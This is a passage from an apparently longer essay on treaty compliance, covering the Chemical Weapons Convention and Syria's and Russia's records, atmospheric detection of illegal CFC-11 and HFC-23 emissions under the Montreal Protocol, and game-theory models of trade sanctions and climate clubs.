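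South Sudan has no known chemical weapons and no stated objection to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 2023, and its diplomats attended an OPCW briefing in Brussels in November 2024. Civil war and weak institutions are the most likely reasons for its delay in joining the CWC.

South Sudan might join if it had administrative help. Egypt and Israel are each waiting for the other, and the OPCW has nothing to offer that would satisfy North Korea.

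### The late joiners

Inter Press Service's *Chemical Arms Treaty Holdouts Include Volatile Syria* (December 2012) listed eight states outside the convention. Four of them (Somalia, Syria, Myanmar and Angola) joined within three years.

Angola's 27-year civil war ended in 2002. The country had no known stockpile to give up, so joining the ban in September 2015 required little more than finishing the paperwork. The OPCW also helps members with peaceful uses of chemistry, which Wasil and colleagues see as an incentive to take part. For a country like Angola, even modest help might outweigh the small burden of membership.

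Myanmar signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but ratified it only in July 2015, after its military rulers had begun political reforms and sought better relations with the West. In 2019 the United States accused Myanmar of failing to declare a chemical weapons programme from the 1980s.

Libya joined the ban in early 2004 as part of a deal to give up its nuclear programme. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and began to destroy it under inspection. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities found and declared several hundred filled shells that his government had hidden. Inspectors had worked in Libya for seven years without finding them. Libya finished destroying the mustard agent in January 2014, and other countries helped remove its remaining chemical ingredients in 2016 so that armed groups could not seize them.

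### Syria joins under threat

Syria had built its chemical arsenal largely to deter Israel, and for twenty years it refused to join the convention. It then used the weapons in its civil war. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, an area of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The American government put the death toll at 1,429.

President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that chemical attacks would cross a "red line", and he now prepared to bomb Syria. The British parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for approval, which it might not have given. Before Congress could vote, Russia proposed that Syria give up the weapons. Syria applied to join the CWC on 14 September, the day the United States and Russia agreed on a plan, and the Security Council endorsed the plan on 27 September. The Council threatened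 measures if Syria did not comply, but imposing them would have required another resolution, which Russia could veto.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them out of the country by June 2014, during a war, and specialists destroyed them at sea and in several other countries. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

The threat of force almost certainly caused Syria to join the ban when it did, since two decades of diplomacy and trade restrictions had not. Russia was also essential because it gave President Bashar al-Assad a way to survive in exchange for giving up weapons that had become a danger to him. But Syria did not give up everything, and the threat became much weaker once the main stockpile had left the country.

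### From findings of use to suspension

Reports of chlorine attacks in Syria began in 2014. The Security Council set up a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW to identify those responsible. The team blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Syria and Russia denied the use of chemical weapons, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate later that year.

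The members of the CWC, none of whom has a veto, voted in June 2018 to create their own investigative team. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that if Syria could still use sarin in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed its entire original stockpile in 2014.

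In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the full conference of members took away its rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold any office in the organisation. No member had received such a penalty before, according to Newsday.

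The suspension had no visible effect on Assad's government. Losing its vote in The Hague mattered little to a regime fighting for its survival with Russian and Iranian support. But the members did not expel Syria, so it was still obliged to accept inspections and destroy its weapons.

Force also had mixed effects. The United States struck a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun. A year later, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed chemical sites. The Douma attack remains the most recent that the OPCW's investigators have attributed to Syrian forces. The strikes may have deterred further attacks, but the government was also winning the war by then and had less need of chemical weapons.

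### Inspectors in Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government accepted every duty that Syria had taken on in 2013. OPCW teams returned in March 2025. Assad's government had declared 26 sites. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme.

Syria's new authorities cooperated, handing over 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages, but they did not control everything they had inherited. Former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the government to keep them there. When its team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The OPCW's director-general told the Executive Council that March that Syrian officials had first said they did not know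 where the cylinders were, then said that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The government opened an investigation.

Fighting in the region forced the inspectors to leave Syria in March 2026. They returned in the spring and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May. On 15 June the government formally added newly discovered weapons and sites to Syria's declaration.

The members' 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all the steps demanded in 2020 before its rights could be restored. In November 2025 they allowed the Executive Council to restore those rights on the basis of progress instead. Inspectors had raised 26 questions about Syria's declaration since 2014, and Abdulghany notes that 19 were still open at the end of June 2026. The council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026)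 reports that the proposal had 67 sponsors.

Restoring the rights early rewarded the government for cooperating. Waiting until every question was answered might have punished it for its predecessor's secrecy. But the early restoration was also risky, because the members gave up their only formal penalty while most of the questions remained open. They kept their inspection powers, however, and on the same day approved a plan to verify the destruction of some of the newly declared material.

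Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August 2026, the first destruction of declared weapons in Syria since 2014. Syria's state news agency reported that they found more suspected equipment in early November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November, also under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). Abdulghany cites an OPCW estimate that the work will need another €12.3 million in 2027.

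In both Syria and Libya, a threatened dictator surrendered most of his chemical stockpile and hid the rest, and inspectors learned the stockpile's full extent only after he fell. The agreements still removed large quantities of chemicals before the governments collapsed. In Syria, where the Islamic State group made and used its own chemical weapons, 1,300 tonnes left in government depots would have been much more dangerous than what Assad kept.

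### Russia, a member too strong to suspend

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes in September 2017. Six months later, someone used a nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived, but another woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing the nerve agent. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the substance. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin had authorised the operation. Russia denies involvement.

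The OPCW also confirmed that a nerve agent of the same family had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. Navalny recovered, but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found a rare lethal toxin in samples from his body. The OPCW's director-general replied that such a poisoning would count as the use of a chemical weapon whatever the toxin's origin. The organisation has not independently investigated whether the poisoning took place as the five governments describe.

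During the war in Ukraine, OPCW experts have examined battlefield samples on three occasions at Ukraine's request and found a riot control agent in several of them. The convention allows police to use such chemicals but forbids their use in war. The United States has accused Russian forces of using them as weapons in Ukraine, along with a more dangerous choking agent. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of chemical attacks. The OPCW has not identified who used the riot control agent, because its members have given it a standing mandate to name perpetrators only in Syria.

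Russia's punishment has been much lighter than Syria's. Western and allied governments expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats after the Salisbury attack and imposed sanctions on officials. In 2019 the treaty's members, including Russia, added the family of nerve agents used in the attack to Schedule 1. The members have repeatedly declined to elect Russia to the Executive Council, but they have not suspended its vote or demanded a challenge inspection. In November 2025 Russia lost its bid for a seat for the third time in a row, while Ukraine won one with 99 votes, according to Particle News' *Ukraine, Slovakia, Slovenia win OPCW council seats as Russia loses bid again*.

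Members can penalise a powerful state more easily in an election than by suspending it, because they only have to prefer a rival candidate. A suspension needs a two-thirds majority and a formal case. The case against Syria had a named culprit, years of investigation and a deadline that Syria had ignored. The case against Russia relies on national intelligence and laboratory results, and the organisation cannot investigate who was responsible without a new decision. Many governments that voted against Syria would also have more to fear from Russian retaliation.

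The members have also been lenient about slow destruction of stockpiles. The United States missed the final deadline of April 2012 by eleven years, and Russia by five. Neither lost any rights, partly because both kept reporting their progress and let inspectors watch. The members treated these openly reported delays as a problem of money and engineering, as the ozone treaty's members did with Russia's missed deadlines.

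### Stigma or low military value

Many people regard chemical weapons as uniquely cruel. The use of gas in the First World War led to a treaty against chemical warfare in 1925, long before governments agreed to give up the weapons. On one view, this stigma explains why almost every state has joined the CWC. A government that stays out has to explain itself, and even those that use the weapons rarely defend doing so. Syria and Russia, for example, denied the Syrian attacks rather than argue that military necessity justified them.

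The alternative explanation is that most armies no longer wanted the weapons. Masks and suits protect trained soldiers, wind can carry gas back towards the attacker, and storing the weapons is dangerous and expensive. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate conventional ones. In 1990 they agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, almost three years before the CWC opened for signature. The convention may therefore have formalised a decision that the two largest possessors of chemical weapons had already made.

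Low military value cannot fully explain why most governments refrain from using chemical weapons, because the weapons still work against people without protection. Iraq used them against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and Assad's forces used them to drive people out of rebel areas. Many governments face lightly equipped rebels, yet few have used chemical weapons against them. Stigma, or fear of the punishment that follows from it, may restrain the others.

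But stigma has been a poor restraint on weapons that armies value. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which campaigners had also condemned as cruel, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never did. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided they needed mines to defend their borders, and all five left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26. None of them has left the CWC, although Russia has been accused of using chemical weapons.

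This comparison suggests that states found the CWC easy to join because chemical weapons had low military value, and that stigma then made staying out or being caught more damaging. The test isn't clean, because revulsion against gas is older and probably stronger than revulsion against mines. But the behavior of outsiders and violators fits this explanation fairly well. North Korea and Assad's Syria had few good substitutes for chemical weapons against the enemies they feared, and Egypt values its refusal to join more than any chemical weapons it may have. If Russia carried out the poisonings blamed on it, the attraction would have been a small, deniable means of killing, which a state can have without a large stockpile and keep after destroying one.

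## Physical measurement: finding hidden producers of banned ozone-depleting gases

The Montreal Protocol relies on its members to tell the Ozone Secretariat each year how much of each controlled chemical they produced, imported and exported. Unlike the International Atomic Energy Agency, the secretariat has no inspectors to check these figures. Self-reporting can expose a government that sends no figures or admits a breach, but it is much weaker against a company that makes a banned gas in secret, because the company's own government may not know.

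### Missing data and admitted breaches

By 1994, 51 developing countries were late with their baseline data, the starting figures used to calculate the treaty's required cuts. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, describes how the Implementation Committee dealt with the worst cases. In 1993 it invited nine governments to explain themselves. Six came, and five governments brought their figures or sent them shortly before the meeting. Mauritania held out until the committee recommended withdrawing its developing-country status, which would have ended its access to the Multilateral Fund, and then sent the data within days.

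The committee pursued missing data, but Victor found that it had never tried to check the accuracy of any country's figures. In 1995 Kuwait and Lebanon had reported consumption too high to qualify for developing-country terms. Kuwait then said that its data contained a typing error, and Lebanon disputed the population estimate. Both may have been right, and both qualified again.

In 1995, before its breach, Russia asked, together with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, for five extra years to phase out CFCs. The committee treated the request as five separate admissions that a country would probably fail to comply. It required Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to submit plans for returning to compliance, and the Global Environment Facility would not fund further projects until the committee had approved them. Russia had ignored repeated requests even for estimates of some of its data, but it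 supplied the full figures once funding depended on them.

Trade limits caused more conflict. Russia wanted to keep exporting to developing countries, which the treaty allowed, and to sell recycled chemicals abroad. The treaty's members barred Russia from re-exporting through other former Soviet states but left the rule on direct sales ambiguous. They adopted the decision "by consensus" although Russia objected. In 1998 donor governments agreed to pay, through the World Bank, to close Russia's CFC factories, and production ended in December 2000. Russia took about as long as it had first requested, but it did so under supervision and with aid that depended on closing the plants.

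Smuggling grew as rich countries phased out CFCs, because many people still owned air conditioners and refrigerators that needed them. The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year in the late 1990s. Some smugglers labelled new gas as recycled, since the two are chemically the same. Others declared that a cargo was only passing through a country and then sold it there. The committee left these cases to national customs services, which could seize shipments but could not measure how much illegal gas the world was producing.

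### The slowdown in the decline of CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam, which traps the gas and releases it over decades. Scientists call this stored gas the bank. Members had reported almost no production since 2006, so emissions should have fallen steadily as the bank emptied.

They rose instead, according to Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. The concentration of CFC-11 at remote measuring stations had fallen by 0.85% a year between 2002 and 2012. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by only about 0.4% a year. Scientists can work out total emissions from such readings with a simple balance:

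emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

The atmosphere held about 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2016. The gas survives for about 57.5 years on average, so sunlight high in the atmosphere destroyed about 92,000 tonnes a year. But the total was shrinking by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have been adding about 69,000 tonnes a year.

With a fuller model, Montzka and colleagues calculated emissions of 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016. That was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or 25 ± 13%, above the average for 2002 to 2012. (The range after ± is one standard deviation, so the true value should fall inside it about two times in three.)

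Changes in air circulation could have slowed the gas's destruction, and simulations suggested that they might account for up to half of the apparent increase. They could not explain all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, and in the simulations this happened only if emissions rose in the north.

Old foam was an unlikely source. The CFC-11 stored in it would have had to escape at twice the earlier rate, and demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions first in rich countries, but American emissions had fallen. Factories making other chemicals can produce some CFC-11 by accident, though probably not nearly enough to explain the emissions. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

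Air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii gave a first clue to the location. After 2012, autumn samples with extra CFC-11 also contained extra amounts of two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities.

### How wind models located the source

Hawaii is too far from Asia for its readings to show how much a particular region emits. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan are much closer to eastern China and take frequent measurements. Researchers subtract the background concentration, which leaves the short-lived peaks from pollution plumes. They then use weather records to trace each air sample backwards and calculate how strongly emissions from each area would have affected it.

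Suppose only two areas, A and B, emit the gas. On Monday, the wind carries nothing from B, and every thousand tonnes of yearly emissions from A would raise the reading by 2 units. The reading is 6 units above background, so A emits 3,000 tonnes a year. On Tuesday, every thousand tonnes would add 1 unit if it came from A and 2 if it came from B. The reading is 5 units above background. A's emissions account for 3 of those units, so B accounts for the other 2 and emits 1,000 tonnes a year. Real studies use thousands of readings, all with some error, and researchers use a statistical method to find the map of emissions that fits them best.

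In 2019, Matt Rigby and colleagues reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, and that the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei (*How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, Dialogue Earth).

The treaty's scientific panel later put the uncertainty at ± 4,000 tonnes. Its *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) attributes 60 ± 40% of the global increase to eastern China. The central estimate leaves 40% of the increase without a known source, and the range for eastern China's share runs from 20% to 100%.

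Better station coverage might have shown where the missing emissions came from. The two stations could reliably detect emissions only from a part of China with about 35% of its population, and few other regions of the world have stations close enough for this method. The missing emissions could have come from elsewhere in China or from another country.

### Foam makers, inspections and the fall in emissions

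The air measurements could trace emissions to a province but not to a factory. In July 2018, two months after the slowdown became public, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, released evidence from eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded that use of CFC-11 in building insulation was "widespread and pervasive". Laboratory tests then confirmed that foam from companies in the investigation contained the gas, according to EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs*. Evidence from eighteen companies could not show how much CFC-11 the whole industry used, but the air measurements gave a sense of the scale.

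China began inspections in 2018 and found illegal production and use. EIA reported that the national plastics association urged its members to boycott illegal foaming agents. The inspectors found much less production than the air measurements implied, but worldwide emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes (26 ± 9%) between 2018 and 2019, returning to their 2008 to 2012 level. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below their 2014 to 2017 average. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute 60 ± 30% of the global decline to this region, so some of the unidentified sources elsewhere had probably stopped too.

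Exposure and enforcement are the most likely reasons for the fall in CFC-11 emissions, which came before the pandemic, but they may not have started it. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually make CFC-12 at the same time. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China began to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, so some producers may have cut back before the findings appeared in May 2018.

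The episode released an extra 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes of CFC-11 by 2019. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how fast the older foam leaks. Chipperfield and colleagues expect these emissions to delay the global ozone layer's return to its 1980 level by 0.4 to 1.3 years, and the recovery over Antarctica by 0.5 to 3.1 years. The illegal foam will also keep leaking, and it may have made eastern China's bank of CFC-11 up to 112,000 tonnes larger in 2019.

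Foreign scientists detected secret CFC-11 production by companies inside a member state without entering a factory, and the government then largely stopped it. The scientists could detect it because CFC-11 has no natural source, lasts for decades and spreads around the world. A producer can hide a plant and forge its papers, but some of the gas will escape during production and use. Uranium in a sealed store releases no comparable signal, and neither does training an AI model. Even though the gas is so easy to detect, emissions had been rising for five years before the findings became public. Stopping the production also depended on the government being willing to act against its own companies.

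### HFC-23, a by-product of legal factories

HFC-23, a hydrofluorocarbon covered by the Kigali Amendment, is a byproduct of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant also used to make other chemicals. Producing this byproduct is legal, but the amendment requires members to destroy it "to the extent practicable" instead of releasing it.

Members' reports imply emissions of about 2,000 tonnes in 2023. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), a report by the treaty's scientific panel, puts actual emissions at 14,200 ± 700 tonnes, which is 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more. Adding other known industrial sources and the small amount that forms in the air does not close the gap.

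China reported that its factories generated 19,200 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023 and released 900. Readings at Gosan showed emissions of 5,600 ± 700 tonnes from eastern China alone. The difference accounts for 40 ± 10% of the global gap. No one knows where most of the rest comes from. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States also report generating the gas, but nobody has estimated their emissions from air measurements since 2019.

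Reports and measurements had agreed well for twenty years before the gap opened in 2015. It then grew as a few developing countries reported destroying more of the gas. Some factories may have released gas that they claimed to have destroyed. The measurements fit this explanation but cannot prove it, because emissions from an unknown source would look the same at a distant station.

Unlike the CFC-11 emissions, this problem has lasted for years after scientists exposed it. Emissions in 2023 were only 16 ± 6% below their 2018–19 peak. Making CFC-11 for foam is a clear offence, but making HCFC-22 may be legal, so inspectors must establish what happened to the plant's waste gas. The members' response has also been mild. A decision published by the Ozone Secretariat invites the countries concerned to report their 2025 figures and examine their sources. Members have also discussed how to monitor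 regions that have no stations, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations. At their meeting in November 2026, a Czech deputy minister was still urging them to track unexplained emissions and the gaps between reports and measurements, according to Agris.cz's *Ochrana ozonové vrstvy je věcí mezinárodní spolupráce, kde ČR hraje důležitou roli* (2026).

### Leaks that the treaty permits

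Some CFC emissions may not breach the treaty. It does not limit the production of ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, meaning ingredients that a factory turns into something else, such as newer refrigerants or plastics. Members only have to report the quantities, though a 1990 amendment urged them to keep leaks low. The concentrations of five lesser-known CFCs rose between 2010 and 2020. Three of them probably escaped while factories were making other chemicals. The other two have no known current use, and their source is still unknown.

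Negotiators exempted feedstock because they expected its use to decline and only 0.5% of it to escape. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. Feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, the trade publication Refindustry reports. The paper projects that losses will average 3.6% of production for the rest of the century if nothing changes, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

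On this projection, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will return to its 1980 level in 2073. If losses fell to 0.5% from 2024, it would reach that level in 2066. This seven-year delay is several times the delay that scientists expect from the illegal CFC-11, although it depends on what factories do over the next five decades. Stricter enforcement of the current limits would not prevent it, because the limits do not apply to feedstock.

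## Game theory and laboratory experiments on when outsiders join

The ozone treaty's trade ban and fund operated at the same time, but a researcher can remove one of them from a mathematical model and recalculate what each state would choose. Economists have done this mostly for climate change, often hoping to repeat the ozone treaty's success.

### Why treaties without penalties stay small

Imagine N identical countries that must each decide whether to stop polluting. Every country that stops gives each country, itself included, a benefit of β. A country that carries on keeps α, the money that stopping would have cost it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, assume that

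βN > α > β > 0,

so every country gains if all of them stop, but each does better still by leaving the work to the others. With N = 5, α = 5 and β = 2, each country gets 10 if everyone stops and 5 if nobody does. If the other four stop, the fifth gets 13 by carrying on: its own 5, plus 2 from each of the others.

A treaty without penalties would attract three of these five countries. The three members get 6 each, more than the 5 they would get without a treaty. Each has a reason to stay, because if one left, the other two would get only 4 each by continuing, so they would give up and the country that left would fall back to 5. But a fourth country would stay out, because it gets 11 as an outsider and would get only 8 by joining.

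With these values of α and β, the treaty would have three members even in a world of 200 countries. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) reports the same maximum for a common type of climate model. The maximum varies by problem, though. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) finds that three countries are too many for some problems, while for others even 200 can cooperate fully.

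### A trade ban with a minimum number of members

In 1997 the economist Scott Barrett added trade to this kind of model. In his version, treaty members threaten not to trade with outsiders. The ban mainly hurts members while the treaty is small, because most of their trading partners are outside it, and mainly hurts outsiders once the treaty is large. This produces two stable outcomes, one in which nobody joins and one in which everybody does.

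A minimum participation clause helps governments reach the second outcome. A government can sign early without giving up any trade, because the treaty binds nobody until enough others have signed. If the clause sets the required number of signatories at the tipping point, the remaining countries will want to join as soon as the treaty takes effect. Barrett finds that a credible trade ban combined with such a clause can sustain full membership. No trade is then lost, because no outsiders remain to exclude. If world trade rules forbade the threat of such a ban, countries would do less about the shared problem than would be best for them as a group.

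A threat of trade sanctions must be credible, and many are not. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that sanctions usually also harm the countries that impose them, so threats of larger sanctions are less credible. He argues that the ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders was credible mainly because members worried about leakage, the shift of production to countries outside the treaty, so closing their markets was in their own interest. Leakage weakens a treaty with few members, but it also gives those members a reason to carry out their threat.

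Barrett's explanation of the ozone treaty is hard to test because a fully effective threat of sanctions never has to be carried out. Few sanctions would therefore be recorded whether the threat was decisive or irrelevant. South Korea, which joined before members had restricted most of the goods it exported, could be an example of either. Other evidence gives some support to the idea of a tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Ulrich Wagner's estimate that early ratifications of the ozone treaty caused later ones. They also point to MARPOL, the agreement against oil pollution from ships, which set a new technical standard for tankers. Coastal states had a reason to turn away tankers that did not meet the standard, so ignoring it became more costly as more ports enforced it.

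Barrett also argues that a threat strong enough to deter countries from staying out of a treaty should deter members from breaching it, because the worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined. Smaller breaches call for smaller punishments, which are more believable. This argument works only for breaches that other members can see and attribute to a government. Such a threat would not have deterred the Chinese foam makers who used illegal CFC-11, because they were hiding from their own government too.

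### The tipping point when outsiders retaliate

An outsider that faces a tariff or a ban will probably respond with its own. Barrett and Dannenberg model this retaliation using tariffs. In their model, a country gains b from free trade with a partner, and a smaller amount, c, when the two impose tariffs on each other. Treaty members stop polluting, while outsiders continue. Countries trade freely within their own group and impose tariffs on the other group.

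Consider one country's decision, and let k be the number of other countries that have joined. That leaves N − 1 − k others outside. If the country joins, it gets

β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − 1 − k),

which is the benefit of k + 1 countries stopping, free trade with the members and a trade war with the outsiders. If it stays out, it gets

α + βk + ck + b(N − 1 − k).

Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that joining is better when

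(b − c)(2k − (N − 1)) > α − β.

The left side is the effect on trade. By joining, the country gains free trade with k members and loses it with N − 1 − k outsiders. The right side is the net cost of stopping pollution, after the country has counted its own benefit. The tipping point is the value of k at which the two sides are equal:

k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c)).

With N = 5, α = 5, β = 2 and c = 0, the tipping point is 2.5 if b is 3, and 3.5 if b is 1. Since countries come in whole numbers, a country joins once three others have done so in the first case, and only once all four others have in the second. The full payoffs show the same thing:

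| Other countries that have joined (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trade gains (b = 3): join | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| High trade gains (b = 3): stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Low trade gains (b = 1): join | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Low trade gains (b = 1): stay out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The threshold for joining is always more than half of the other countries. If exactly half have joined, a new member gains as many free-trading partners as it loses, but it still has to pay to stop polluting, so it needs extra trading partners to make up for that cost. Staying out is therefore safer for a government that has no idea what the others will do. If each is as likely to join as not, it should expect half to join, which is too few.

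The table also shows how a minimum participation clause protects early signatories. With low trade gains, a country that joins alone sees its payoff fall from 9 to 2. If the treaty takes effect only after four countries have signed, a lone signatory keeps its 9. Once four have signed, the fifth does better by joining, which gives everyone 14. With high trade gains, a clause that requires three signatures is slightly less safe, because three members on their own would get 12 each, less than the 17 they had before the treaty. They depend on the other two joining out of self-interest.

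Cheaper substitutes reduce α, which also lowers the tipping point. When trade gains are low, reducing α from 5 to 3 lowers the tipping point from 3.5 to 2.5, as much as tripling the gains from trade would. This may be, in simple form, what happened as alternatives to CFCs came onto the market. But however cheap substitutes become, the tipping point in this model stays above half the number of others as long as joining costs anything.

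An outsider's incentive to join a treaty depends on how much of its own trade is with members, and a few large markets can account for most of that trade. The number of members can therefore be a poor guide to the pressure on outsiders. The trade ban in the Kigali Amendment needed only 70 ratifications, well under half of the ozone treaty's 198 parties, which would be too few to tip the rest into joining if all parties were identical. The original Montreal Protocol accounted for differences in market size by requiring ratification by at least 11 parties that together represented two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals.

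### Outsiders that need nothing from members

If b equals c, a country loses nothing when members stop trading with it. The left side of the inequality is then zero however many countries have joined, while the cost on the right side remains. There is no tipping point, so the country stays out even if every other country is a member.

The ban also fails if the outsider gains something from trade, but too little. The most it can lose from exclusion is (b − c)(N − 1), the value of free trade with all the other countries, and this must be more than α − β for the ban to work. If b were 0.5 in the example, the tipping point would be 5, but there are only four other countries.

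A country can be in this position because it makes the controlled goods itself, as India and China could with CFCs, or because it places a very high value on what the treaty forbids. For a government that regards nuclear weapons as essential to its survival, α is so large that few trade losses would outweigh it. The members can try to increase the loss from exclusion by restricting trade in other goods, as they do with sanctions. They can also pay the outsider, or try to change what makes it value the forbidden activity so highly.

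### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes extending the penalty to all goods. Club members would keep their domestic price on carbon dioxide emissions above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing them causes much pollution. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it does not have to match the carbon emitted in making each product, which would be very difficult to calculate.

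Nordhaus tested 44 versions of the club in a 15-region model of the world economy, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% brought full or nearly full membership. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible benefit. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, because cutting emissions becomes much more expensive as the carbon price rises, while the penalty for staying out remains the same at a given tariff.

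The results depend on the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus would change international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid any response to them. In his example of the United States, the other rich countries have already joined, the carbon price is $25, and the tariff is 4%. Joining would lose the United States $8.2 billion a year without the tariff, but gain it $44.1 billion with the tariff. Of this $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from escaping the penalty and $36.7 billion comes from taxing the remaining outsiders, who are not allowed to tax it back. Without the gain from taxing outsiders, the advantage of joining would shrink to $7.4 billion, even before any damage from retaliation.

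Barrett and Dannenberg object that outsiders could not credibly promise to accept the tariffs. A country normally keeps its own tariffs low because it expects others to do the same, so it has little reason to continue once they have raised theirs. Barrett calls the promise implausible in his lecture slides, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*. Retaliation makes a large difference even in the five-country example. Suppose that b is 3 and that a tariff without retaliation gives the country imposing it 4 and the target −1. The first country to join would then get 18 by joining and 17 by staying out, so the club would grow from nothing without any coordination. If outsiders retaliate, the first country to join gets 2.

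Nordhaus describes his club as an idealised example and warns that it should go ahead only if its benefits justify the danger to the world trading system. The ozone treaty ran less risk of starting a trade war because its ban covered a narrow group of products. Countries that threaten an outsider's whole economy have more influence over it, but they also give it a stronger reason to retaliate.

Even a strong penalty may not make full membership worthwhile. In an early draft of a study of climate clubs, Bourany (2024) calculated that the best club would include every country except Russia, with a carbon tax of $100 a tonne and a 50% tariff on outsiders. Without free riding, the ideal tax would be $150, so the members accept a lower tax to attract more countries and still leave out one large producer. This compromise is reasonable for an additive risk such as climate change, but it would be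 much less acceptable if a single outsider could cause the whole disaster.

### When members also have to pay

A trade penalty may be too weak for a country that has little to gain from the treaty's success. In the example of five countries with low trade gains, if pollution does not harm one of them, its own β is zero. When the other four have joined, this country gets 4 by joining, all from trade, and 5 by staying out, because it avoids the cost of stopping its pollution. A side payment of slightly more than 1 would change its decision.

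The payment would be a bargain for the members, because each of the four gets 11 without the fifth country and 14 with it, a total gain of 12. The payment would also stabilise the treaty, since without the fifth country any one of the four could get 12 by leaving, compared with 11 by staying. The $80 million that helped to bring India and China into the ozone treaty may have similarly protected the gains from other countries' membership.

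The trade penalty reduces the payment by about four-fifths. Without it, the fifth country would keep its free trade whatever it did, and the members would have to pay slightly more than 5, the full cost of stopping. But some of that saving comes at the fifth country's expense. It had 9 before the treaty existed and has only 5 after joining and receiving a payment of 1.

Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, not against countries with no interest in the problem. He thinks the ozone treaty's payments to developing countries helped make its threat of sanctions fair. In the example, a payment of just over 1 would be enough to secure membership, but a fair payment would be 5.

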